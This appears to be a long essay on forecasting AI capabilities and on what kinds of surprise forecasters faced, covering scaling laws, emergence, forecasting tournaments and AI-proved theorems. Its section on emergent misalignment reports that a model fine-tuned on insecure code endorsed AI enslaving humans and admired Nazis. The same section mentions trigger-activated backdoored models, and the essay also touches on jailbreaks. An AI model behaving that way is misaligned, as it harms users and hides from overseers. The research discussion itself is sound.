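Schaeffer, who led the mirage paper, later worked with Schoelkopf and colleagues to investigate why forecasting remained so difficult. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) follows individual multiple-choice questions through the steps of scoring, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

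Scoring starts with the probability a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On a science test called ARC Challenge, the correlation between this probability and computation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The next step compares the correct answer only with the other options offered, and this reduced the share of questions with such a high correlation to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong lowered the correlations again.

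Whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose it gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If the other three options get 0.2 each, it answers correctly, but if one of them gets all the remaining 0.6, it answers wrongly. To forecast accuracy, someone therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option too, and these vary by many orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right answer. Adding more questions doesn't average this out, because a shift from one wrong option to another can change accuracy without any opposite shift to cancel it. The Brier score has the same weakness, since it also depends on the wrong options. So a metric that makes a curve look smoother may still not make it easier to forecast.

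In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or rose suddenly after a flat start.

The 39% applies to one set of models and one type of curve. A task with a steep S-curve counted as irregular, although Ruan and colleagues' method might have handled it. A task's category also depended on the experiment. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer options, among other changes. One study found no trend on a set of yes-or-no questions because its models' losses were too similar, while a study with a wider range of losses found one. Anyone who reads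 that small models showed no trend on a task should therefore check how many models the researchers tested and how much those models differed.

Training small models poorly can also hide a trend. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (October 2026) reported that scaling laws for loss appear in models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after an extensive search for good hyperparameters, the settings of the training process. They saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, but it was visible with 64 and accurate with 256. Good settings are easier to find for larger models. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 7.9% at 4 million.

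Models this small train in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so a lack of warning from them may sometimes mean only that nobody searched hard enough. The same work found that extrapolation still has statistical limits because small errors compound. Predicting loss also isn't enough to predict abilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues assume, from earlier research, that models with equal loss and the same training data have equal abilities, but note that those abilities can be hard to know in advance.

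### Warnings from inside a model

Two papers from 2026 look for better signals than loss or test scores. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) have a model read an expert's solution to a problem instead of writing its own. At each word, they record the probability the model assigned to the expert's next step, its uncertainty, and other measures. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps, and a test that marks only final answers would miss this progress.

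Patel and colleagues used early versions of one model with 7 billion parameters to forecast its scores on ten benchmarks after about 18 times as much training. Their method's average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computation. But it was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on one of the others it was off by 6.9 points while the forecast from computation was almost exactly right. They have not shown that it works for hard reasoning problems or for tasks in which models act as agents.

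The other paper, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), predicts when induction heads will form during training. An induction head is a part of a transformer that continues repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once and "Mrs" comes up again, the head makes "Dalloway" more likely. A simpler part that looks back at the previous word develops before induction heads do, and Howe used it as an early sign.

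In 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds, induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The warning sign appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, with about 15% of the time to emergence remaining. A rule based on loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps' notice, so it was in effect detecting the change as it happened.

Howe then fixed a rule, published it, and tested it on new models with a different design or a different artificial language. Induction appeared within the predicted range in 19 of 20 runs. But when Howe halved the speed of learning in a further experiment, the gap between the sign and the event more than doubled, and a rule based on a fixed number of steps no longer worked. The ratio stayed roughly constant, with induction appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the sign had appeared. A new rule that predicted a ratio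 between 1.11 and 1.36 was right in all five blind tests.

Howe also trained models that could not develop induction, to see whether the sign would give false alarms. This is a more severe test than most forecasters of AI abilities have used on their warnings. The sign gave no false alarms in the first language. In a language where looking back at the previous word was useful for other reasons, it gave a false alarm in all ten such models, and Howe had to combine it with a second sign to eliminate them.

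However, the models were tiny. They had at most two layers, learned artificial languages, and ran on a single gaming graphics card. Howe states that the results don't show that the method works on the largest models. Researchers know which mechanism comes before induction, but not what comes before most of the abilities people worry about. A company that trains one enormous model also has no other runs to compare it with.

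The table compares what the forecasts achieved.

| Forecast | Evidence | Reach | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | Loss of smaller models | 10,000 times the computation | Very close |
| GPT-4's coding scores | Rare successes of smaller models | 1,000 times the computation | Close, except on the easiest problems; the hardest left out |
| Thresholds on four benchmarks | Small models after fine-tuning | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation | Within 0.1 nats |
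| Scores on "emergent" tasks | Weaker models' scores on other tests | Stronger models, given their scores on other tests | Much better than from computation alone |
| Ten benchmark scores of one model | Its reading of expert solutions | 18 times the training | 2.4 points off on average |
| Formation of induction heads | A simpler mechanism that forms earlier | The last 15% or so of the time to emergence | 24 of 25 blind forecasts right |

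Predictions reach furthest for loss and for abilities that small models already show. For abilities still at chance, the best prediction in the table reaches only to models trained with about four times the computation. If each generation of models uses ten times the computation of the last, and an ability appears only at the end of a model's training, that warning would come when training was about a quarter done. The company might still have time to prepare, but the public would probably hear nothing until the release.

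### What was left to be surprised about

The forecasting results show what a well-informed person could still have gotten wrong. Investigators should compare this with what people actually believed, because the difference is the part of the surprise that better measurement might have removed.

A threshold metric can jump even though a smoother score, which someone could have measured, improves steadily. Suppose answers are ten tokens long, and the loss per token halves with each tenfold increase in computation, from 1.6 to 0.8 to 0.4. The exact-match formula, here e^(−10 × loss), gives these three models scores of about 0%, 0.03% and 1.8%, which look hopeless. But a forecaster who had recorded the losses could have calculated that, if the trend continued, the next three models would score about 14%, 37% and 61%. She could then be surprised only by when somebody trained those models. Someone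 who saw only the exact-match scores and decided that models would never manage the task was surprised that they could do it at all, but could have avoided that surprise by looking at the losses.

Exam questions are a harder case, because several continuous metrics also stayed flat until the threshold. Fine-tuning small models might have revealed that threshold a little ahead of time. Further ahead, forecasters had no good way to tell whether an ability would ever appear, and reasonable people could disagree about it.

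When identical training runs give different results, even a perfect forecaster can't know when an ability will appear. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that some of its smaller test models learned to continue a simple repeated pattern, while others that differed only in their random seeds never did. In the earlier invented example, 20%, 50% and 80% of runs succeed at three successive sizes. If a developer trains one model of each size, the ability has a 20% chance of appearing first at the smallest size, 40% at the middle one and 32% at the largest, with an 8% chance that all three fail. A forecaster who knew these numbers exactly should still expect about 1.8 bits of surprisal. If her actual surprise is close to that, the investigators don't need to explain it or blame anyone for it.

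None of the methods in the table can warn of an ability that nobody has thought to test for, because each starts with a task that somebody has chosen. Snell and colleagues needed examples of the task, Patel and colleagues needed expert solutions, and Howe needed to know which mechanism to look for. An untested ability therefore remains a surprise about whether it would appear, even if it grew slowly.

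Ganguli and colleagues demonstrated this with a task they thought language models should never do. They gave models short descriptions of people arrested in Florida and asked which of them would commit another crime. Accuracy rose with model size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial program for this purpose. The model's racial bias was similar to that of COMPAS, or worse when the description included race. Nobody had set out to give the models this ability, and anyone who hadn't run the test would have had no reason to suspect it.

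Finally, people who expect an ability to come from a larger model may instead find it in an existing one through better elicitation. This is a surprise about how the ability is obtained. GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning is an example for anyone who had expected to wait for its successor. Another comes from AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic, which in effect gave them access to the whole of GPT-3.

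Once people know a technique, they can forecast some of its effects. Ruan and colleagues used weak models to predict how much writing out the reasoning would help stronger models on mathematics problems, and the predictions were fairly accurate. But they could do this only after someone had invented the technique. An investigator should therefore check whether the technique was already public when people made their forecasts, because if it was, they could have tried it on the models they had.

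### Whether a mirage should have surprised anyone

The mirage paper could be taken to imply that nobody should have been surprised by emergence, which is roughly right for some tasks. Someone who had tracked the number of wrong digits in GPT-3's long sums, and understood how exact-match scoring works, had little reason to be surprised when the score rose sharply.

This argument fails in general for two reasons. First, some jumps remain after a change of metric. Snell and colleagues scored MMLU and a common-sense test by the probability of the right answer, and both still showed a flat stretch followed by a rise. Second, a curve that does become smooth can still be hard to forecast, as the results on multiple-choice questions show.

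The argument also assumes that somebody had the smooth score at the time. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo published their analysis in 2023, three years after GPT-3. A forecaster in 2019 had to choose a metric without seeing the 2020 results, while later researchers could choose one because it made those results look orderly.

A small error in forecasting the smooth score can lead to a large error in forecasting the score people care about. Suppose a task needs 100 correct tokens in a row, and a forecaster expects the next model to get each token right 97% of the time. If the model gets each token right 99% of the time, her forecast was off by only two percentage points. But she would have predicted an exact-match score of about 5%, and the model scores about 37%.

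The word "nobody" is also a problem, because people had different evidence. Staff at OpenAI had a forecast of GPT-4's coding scores before its training ended. The public learned of the forecast and the result together, in March 2023. So the same score could be close to what the company expected and still shock an equally intelligent person outside it.

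## Surprise about whether a capability would appear

People who thought an AI ability was impossible can look just as shocked when it appears as people who expected it to appear ten years later than it did. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the probability each person gave beforehand that the ability would appear by a specified date far in the future.

People were surprised about whether a capability would appear if they had given it a negligible probability of appearing. There is no natural cut-off for "negligible", but 5% is reasonable if the investigator picks it before reading the forecasts. People who gave no probability because the question had never occurred to them were also surprised in this way, but showing that requires different evidence.

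### Ruled out or never considered

The best evidence that someone thought an ability impossible is a dated statement that it cannot happen, preferably with the argument for it. A statement that the ability is far off isn't enough. In 2022, for example, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that "we sit a long way from my dream task", which was to have an AI fill in the details of his informal proofs and verify them. Calling the task a dream suggests that he thought it was possible.

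Recollections are harder to interpret. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, says he "failed to imagine" that within five years AI models would find the proofs themselves. He may never have thought of the idea, or he may just not have imagined it happening so soon. In his 2022 article, he argued that machine learning was bringing most of the benefits of P = NP, which would mean that computers could quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Finding proofs would be one of those benefits, so he was probably wrong more about when it would happen than about whether it could.

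To show that nobody had considered an ability, investigators have to look in the places where people would have mentioned it, such as lists of risks, developers' test suites and forecasting sites. If they find no mention, the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they searched. It also helps if the discoverers found the ability by accident, since that suggests they weren't looking for it.

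Investigators can also describe the result to people who haven't heard of it and ask how surprising it would be. But the question prompts people to consider the result even if they never had before, so their answers show what they would have thought if asked. Investigators can't tell from these answers who had ruled the result out and who had never thought of it.

### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

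In May 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. A user could write some English sentences with their French translations, add one more English sentence, and get a usable translation. At the time, researchers usually taught a language model a new task by fine-tuning it on thousands of examples.

Part of this was already known in 2001, when Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell trained a network to learn simple functions from examples in its input, without changing its parameters. They trained it specifically to do this, so it was still unknown whether a network would learn to do the same just from predicting text.

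Tests of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, had largely settled the question in 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford and colleagues put pairs of English and French sentences into GPT-2's prompt and asked for another translation. From English to French, it scored 5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, which was slightly worse than translating word by word with a dictionary. From French to English, it scored 11.5, which surprised the researchers because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training text.

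The method worked much better in 2020 than it had before. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported that GPT-3 scored 39.2 when translating from French to English. On a benchmark of factual questions, GPT-2 had answered about 4% correctly and GPT-3 answered 29.9%. GPT-3's larger size probably does not explain the whole improvement in translation, because its training text also contained more French.

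Researchers who knew the GPT-2 results could therefore be surprised only by how soon the ability became useful. Brown and colleagues argued that the ability might improve with scale because loss did, but they published the argument together with the results, so it isn't a forecast. People who had never heard of GPT-2 had no expectations about the ability.

Researchers could have avoided being surprised that the ability existed. Public evidence pointed directly to it, and anyone could easily have tried a few prompts on GPT-2. OpenAI had drawn the right conclusion, or at least bet on it, by training a model more than 100 times as large. But GPT-2's scores did not show how good the larger model would be, so a researcher who expected a modest improvement had not made an obvious mistake.

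### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that teaching a model one narrow bad habit could make it behave badly in general. This was a change in behaviour rather than a new capability, since the model could already write the offensive sentences it now produced. The study is still useful here because the team measured other researchers' surprise before publishing.

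Evans (2025) describes the experiment in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a novice asks for simple Python code and the assistant provides code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model about subjects other than code. When asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. It also expressed admiration for the Nazis and gave dangerous advice.

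Training on secure code had no such effect. In practice, neither did training on the same kind of flawed code when users had asked for it and given a reason. The effect is "emergent" in that nobody trained for it, but it was not abrupt. Evans showed that the rate of misaligned answers rose gradually during training, along with the rate of insecure code.

Before publishing, the team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to the team's account, quoted in Boing Boing (2025), the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* adds that the researchers worked on AI safety and that the team found the effect by chance.

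This is much better evidence than asking people afterwards, because the respondents didn't know which results were real, so hindsight couldn't affect their answers. But they rated surprise rather than probability, so we can't convert the ratings into bits. A long list of specific results may also contain many that would be surprising, just as each of 20 laboratories is unlikely to be first. A result's rating is therefore most informative when compared with the ratings of the other results on the list.

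The *Nature* referees for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* disagreed about how surprising its result was. In the published reports, one referee called the leap from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". Another first called it "an unexpected generalisation effect", but objected in the next round that it wasn't surprising, because Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. Narrow training could disturb that direction and so affect the model's behaviour everywhere.

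Hindsight may have influenced this objection, although in the first report the referee had already asked about the refusal direction. The argument also leads to a wrong prediction. A model that had lost its ability to refuse would comply with harmful requests, but Evans reports that the model trained on insecure code mostly still refused them. It behaved quite differently from a jailbroken model, which people have manipulated into ignoring its safety training.

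A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), makes a stronger case that the effect was predictable. The team measured how close 822 prompts were to the harmful training examples in the original model's internal representations. After training on those examples, the model tended to give more evil answers to closer prompts. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the team averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model, but the pattern held in many layers.

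Their method predicts which prompts will get the worst answers once someone knows that this sort of training makes models malicious. It doesn't show that anyone in 2024 could have predicted the malice. A prompt's distance from the training examples isn't enough alone to predict how training will change the model's answer, since harmless training examples are also close to some prompts.

The effect also varies with the experiment's design. When Li and colleagues rewrote the training examples in another format, for example by presenting medical advice as computer code, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because of differences in response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the questions.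 So a researcher who predicted "no effect" in 2024 would have been nearly right about some versions of the experiment.

The surprise was probably unavoidable. Anyone with access to fine-tuning could have run the experiment, but they would have had to choose it from an enormous number of possible ones, and the best-known evidence suggested the result would be a loss of refusals instead. The team made the discovery by accident, so it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the result.

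Companies could still have caught the problem by asking every fine-tuned model a range of unrelated questions, even without a theory of what might go wrong. They would have had to ask repeatedly, because one of the *Nature* referees put the misalignment rate for models other than GPT-4o at about 3% or less. At 3%, it takes about 100 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. Even repeated questions would miss misalignment that depends on a hidden trigger, as in the models Evans describes, which wrote insecure code only after a certain signal and showed no misalignment without it.

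### Surprising answers and surprising proofs

*Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems on 6 October 2026. Twenty days later, OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. People could be surprised both by what turned out to be true and by the fact that an AI had shown it.

Theorists already distinguished surprising theorems from surprising proofs. Computational Complexity (2018), the blog Fortnow writes with the computer scientist Bill Gasarch, said of several unexpected proofs that "the theorems themselves surprised no one". In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, Gasarch (2026) makes the same distinction about one of OpenAI's results, a better lower bound on van der Waerden numbers, which concern patterns that must appear in any colouring of the integers. He is surprised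 that someone has proved the bound, but not that it is true.

Experts disagreed about the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns large systems of simple equations where some assignment of values satisfies 99% of the equations. According to the conjecture, even finding an assignment that satisfies 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, never doubted the conjecture, although many of her colleagues did. The answer therefore surprised some of them but not her.

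The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the clearest case of a surprising answer. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes an OpenAI algorithm that takes time 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))), which grows more slowly than any exponential 2^(cn).

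Gasarch wrote a note calling the hypothesis "widely believed" about two years before he published it unchanged in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). In the note, he also endorsed two beliefs about the speed of everyday algorithms. An Anthropic model helped refute both in early October. By his own count, he was right about one of four beliefs, the Unique Games Conjecture.

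The note is valuable because it records his reasons as well as his beliefs. He did not count the many failed attempts to find a fast algorithm for 3-SAT as mathematical evidence. He also believed that P ≠ NP because a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them. He regretted that he had no similar theorem for the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

So a careful reader could have known that the case for the hypothesis was weak, even though it would have been hard for anyone to know that it was false. We would expect attempts to find a fast algorithm to fail if none exists, but also if one exists and is very hard to find. In 2016, Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* said that nobody could be completely confident that a stronger version of the hypothesis was true, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove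 it soon. That forecast held for more than ten years.

The refutation is also narrow. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. So the algorithm does not refute engineers who believed only that 3-SAT has no practical shortcut in the worst case.

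OpenAI's October result on matrix multiplication was less surprising as an answer. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as a power of n, and decades of work had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37. One of the October manuscripts lowered it to 2.25. Many researchers had expected the true exponent to be 2, so they already thought faster methods existed. The size of the improvement could still surprise them, as could the fact that an AI had made it.

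### Whether AI would find the proofs

Most of these theorists' earlier statements suggest that they expected AI to prove hard theorems, or at least thought it possible, but not so soon. In an older post, *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson wondered whether "superintelligent cyborgs" might one day prove that P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) reproduced a slide from a mathematics conference that described proofs as "amenable to chess techniques". The slide's author evidently expected machines to get good at proofs.

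In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls that in 2006 he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by 2011, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026. By January 2026 he was thinking it would take another 10 to 20 years. He reports these predictions from memory, and they concern a proof by anyone, not just by AI, but they are clearly about when a proof would appear.

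In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) recounts a conversation on 1 September in which he promised to write about AI and mathematics once an AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Fortnow said this might not happen for a while, and Gasarch agreed. A week later, OpenAI announced that it had solved one.

But for Gasarch, one proof comes closer to a surprise about whether a capability would appear. Erdős and Turán conjectured that a set of positive integers contains arbitrarily long evenly spaced sequences if the sum of its reciprocals is infinite. Mathematicians had proved this for sequences of three numbers. Gasarch thought people might manage four, but that anything longer was out of reach. OpenAI proved the conjecture for sequences of every length.

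Whether the October surprise was avoidable depends on when people formed their expectations. In January there was little sign that AI would settle famous problems within the year. Erdős's unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 16 April the mathematician Thomas Bloom listed it as a hard problem, partly to correct the impression that AI was solving only neglected puzzles. vzocca notes in *A Discovery by Accident?* that an OpenAI model solved it about five weeks later.

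Gasarch suggested in May that such results might remain rare. OpenAI then solved ten more problems in August and the Millennium Prize Problem in September. By the start of October, someone who still thought AI would not solve another major problem for years was ignoring strong public evidence to the contrary.

But some careful people had misleading evidence. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen says he tried GPT-5.5 on one of his favourite open problems and it made little progress. A month later OpenAI, which had a better model than the one he had access to, sent him a solution.

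Even a forecaster who saw the trend could not have said which problems the model would solve. Aaronson reports that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems, so it solved about 9%. A forecaster who knew only this rate would have been surprised by 3.4 bits at a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but she would have given a 62% chance that the model would solve at least one of any ten problems on the list, assuming the problems were equally hard and independent. It was reasonable for Moshkovitz not to expect that her own problem would be solved, but much less reasonable for theorists as a group to expect that none of theirs would be.

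### Lengthening the horizon

Gasarch's title refers to conjectures he thought nobody would prove in his lifetime. If the period considered is his lifetime, he was surprised about whether they would be proved, but if it runs to 2200, he may only have been surprised about when. Someone could object that this distinction is arbitrary, because almost any surprise about whether something will happen becomes a surprise about when if the investigator waits long enough.

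The arithmetic partly supports the objection. Suppose a forecaster gives an ability a 1% chance of arriving by 2026, 5% by 2030, 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, and it arrives in 2026. The table shows how her surprise splits under three different end dates for "ever".

| End date for "ever" | Whether (bits) | When (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| 2050 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
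| 2100 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 6.6 |

Moving the end date shifts bits between the two columns without changing the total. An investigator can therefore choose 2030 to make it look as if forecasters missed the possibility entirely, or 2100 to make it look as if they were only slightly pessimistic.

But a later end date cannot remove all the surprise about whether an ability will appear if the forecaster thinks it may never come. Someone who gives "never" a 70% chance will have at least 1.7 bits of this surprise if the ability appears, however late the end date is. And someone who never considered the ability gave it no probability for any date. Before Betley and colleagues' experiment, nobody seems to have expected that, by 2040, training a model on insecure code would lead it to express admiration for Hitler, so a later end date doesn't turn that surprise into one about timing.

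The objection is strongest for famous mathematical problems, where people had asked the question and usually expected an answer eventually. Even there, a forecaster's reasons can help distinguish doubt about when a capability will appear from doubt about whether it will. Someone who says that models need more computation is making a claim about time, while someone who says that predicting text can never produce a new idea is describing a limit on what such a machine can do, however long we wait.

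If the reasons are missing, the investigators should take the end date from a decision that depended on the forecast. A student choosing a research career in 2020 needed to know what AI would do by about 2060, while a journal planning its refereeing needed to know only about the next year. The same forecast can then lead to a surprise about when the capability would appear for the student, but about whether it would appear for the journal, because their decisions covered different periods.

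Reports of a forecast should include any end date it gives. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a central estimate of about 8% for the chance of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can, by the end of 2036. The remaining 92% includes the possibility that it arrives later.

Fortnow still has an expectation that could lead to this kind of surprise. In November 2026 he wrote that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but still believed that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. This is a claim about what AI can do, and he set no end date for it. If he added his probabilities for an AI proof by 2030, 2050 and 2100, a later investigator could tell how much of any surprise was about whether AI could find a proof and how much was about when.

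## Surprise about when a capability would appear

AI has often surprised people who expected an ability but thought it was further off. These mistakes are the easiest to measure because forecasters have for several years attached probabilities to dates and scores, so investigators can check how wrong they were and in which direction.

### Scoring a wrong date

A forecast can be scored by the percentile at which the outcome fell, which is the share of the forecaster's probability on dates up to the actual one. Suppose a forecaster gives an ability a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2027, 50% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. If it arrives at the end of 2027, it falls at her 20th percentile. That is earlier than she expected, but she gave it a one in five chance of coming by then, so she has little to explain. An arrival at the end of 2025 would fall at her 5th percentile,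 or 4.3 bits of surprisal.

Forecasters usually predict what score will be reached on a benchmark by a given date. If progress is faster than they expected, the actual score falls at a high percentile of their forecast. If they had instead predicted when a given score would be reached, the actual date would fall at a low percentile.

A single percentile is weak evidence about a forecaster, but many of them can show whether she tends to predict dates that are too early or too late. If her probabilities are well calibrated, about half the outcomes will fall on each side of her median and about one in ten outside her 90% interval. Suppose 8 out of 10 abilities arrive before her median dates. Luck alone would produce 8 or more early arrivals about 5% of the time, so her forecasts are probably too late. This assumes the outcomes are independent, but one new model often raises the scores on several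 benchmarks at once, so ten questions about the same year may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

The timing of the scoring also affects how accurate a forecaster looks. If someone predicted in 2021 when each of 20 abilities would appear, the abilities that had appeared by 2026 would mostly be the early ones, and the late ones would be missing from the record. Almost any forecaster's dates would then look too late. The safest questions are about whether an ability will appear by a fixed date, because they can be scored on that date either way.

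### How the forecasts did

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared their predictions for June 2022 with the results. The questions covered MMLU and three other benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, which Steinhardt had helped to create. Of the other two, one tested whether models could recognise actions in videos, and the other whether they could recognise objects in pictures altered to fool them.

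| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The contest's small prizes and the limit Hypermind's software put on how wide a distribution people could enter may have contributed, but a forecast made outside the contest, with no limit on the width, also seems to have underestimated progress. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

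The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva model, which Google happened to release on the day the question closed. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) gives the best previously published score as 6.9%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. A one-day change hardly matters if we compare dates instead of scores. The Hypermind forecasters expected 52% in June 2025, so a score of 50% arrived about three years early.

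Some forecasters did much better in the next round. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the distributions that he and others had published in the summer of 2022. By June 2023 the top score on MATH had reached 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the top score on MMLU had reached 86.4%, the 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Two questions are a small sample, but small errors in opposite directions are encouraging. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution.

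The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament between June and October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament's 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened.

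| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad result had a surprisal of about 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts. But participants in the same tournament were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply cautious about all technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50.

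AI researchers in general have expected even slower progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems in September 2026, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

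Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys in this series, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task fell from 2060 to 2047. But the 2023 respondents gave 2116 for the automation of every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, so the wording of the question evidently had a large effect. An investigator should be careful about treating any one of these dates as what "the field" believed.

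Forecasts for the end of 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of whom had heard about it through a newsletter or social media posts on AI. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills (62% forecast, 82% actual). They also expected three leading AI companies to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion.

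Todd did worse on FrontierMath, although he made his forecast later. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. On both tests he expected faster progress than most of his forecasting panel did.

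Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the past 18 months and experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He was writing in October, when a forecast for December could already have proved too low but not too high. This exaggerates the pattern a little, but it can't explain a gap as large as the one between 32% and 94%.

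### Forecasts that came too early

In the best-known mistakes in the history of AI, researchers instead expected capabilities too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous catalogue, includes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, when it actually took 39. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.

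Driverless cars are a more recent example. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but at the end of 2020 it had none. A car may handle most situations well, which is what people see in demonstrations, and still be far from usable, because passengers need it to handle nearly everything. If it deals correctly with each of 1,000 situations on a journey 99.9% of the time, it completes the journey without a mistake only 37% of the time.

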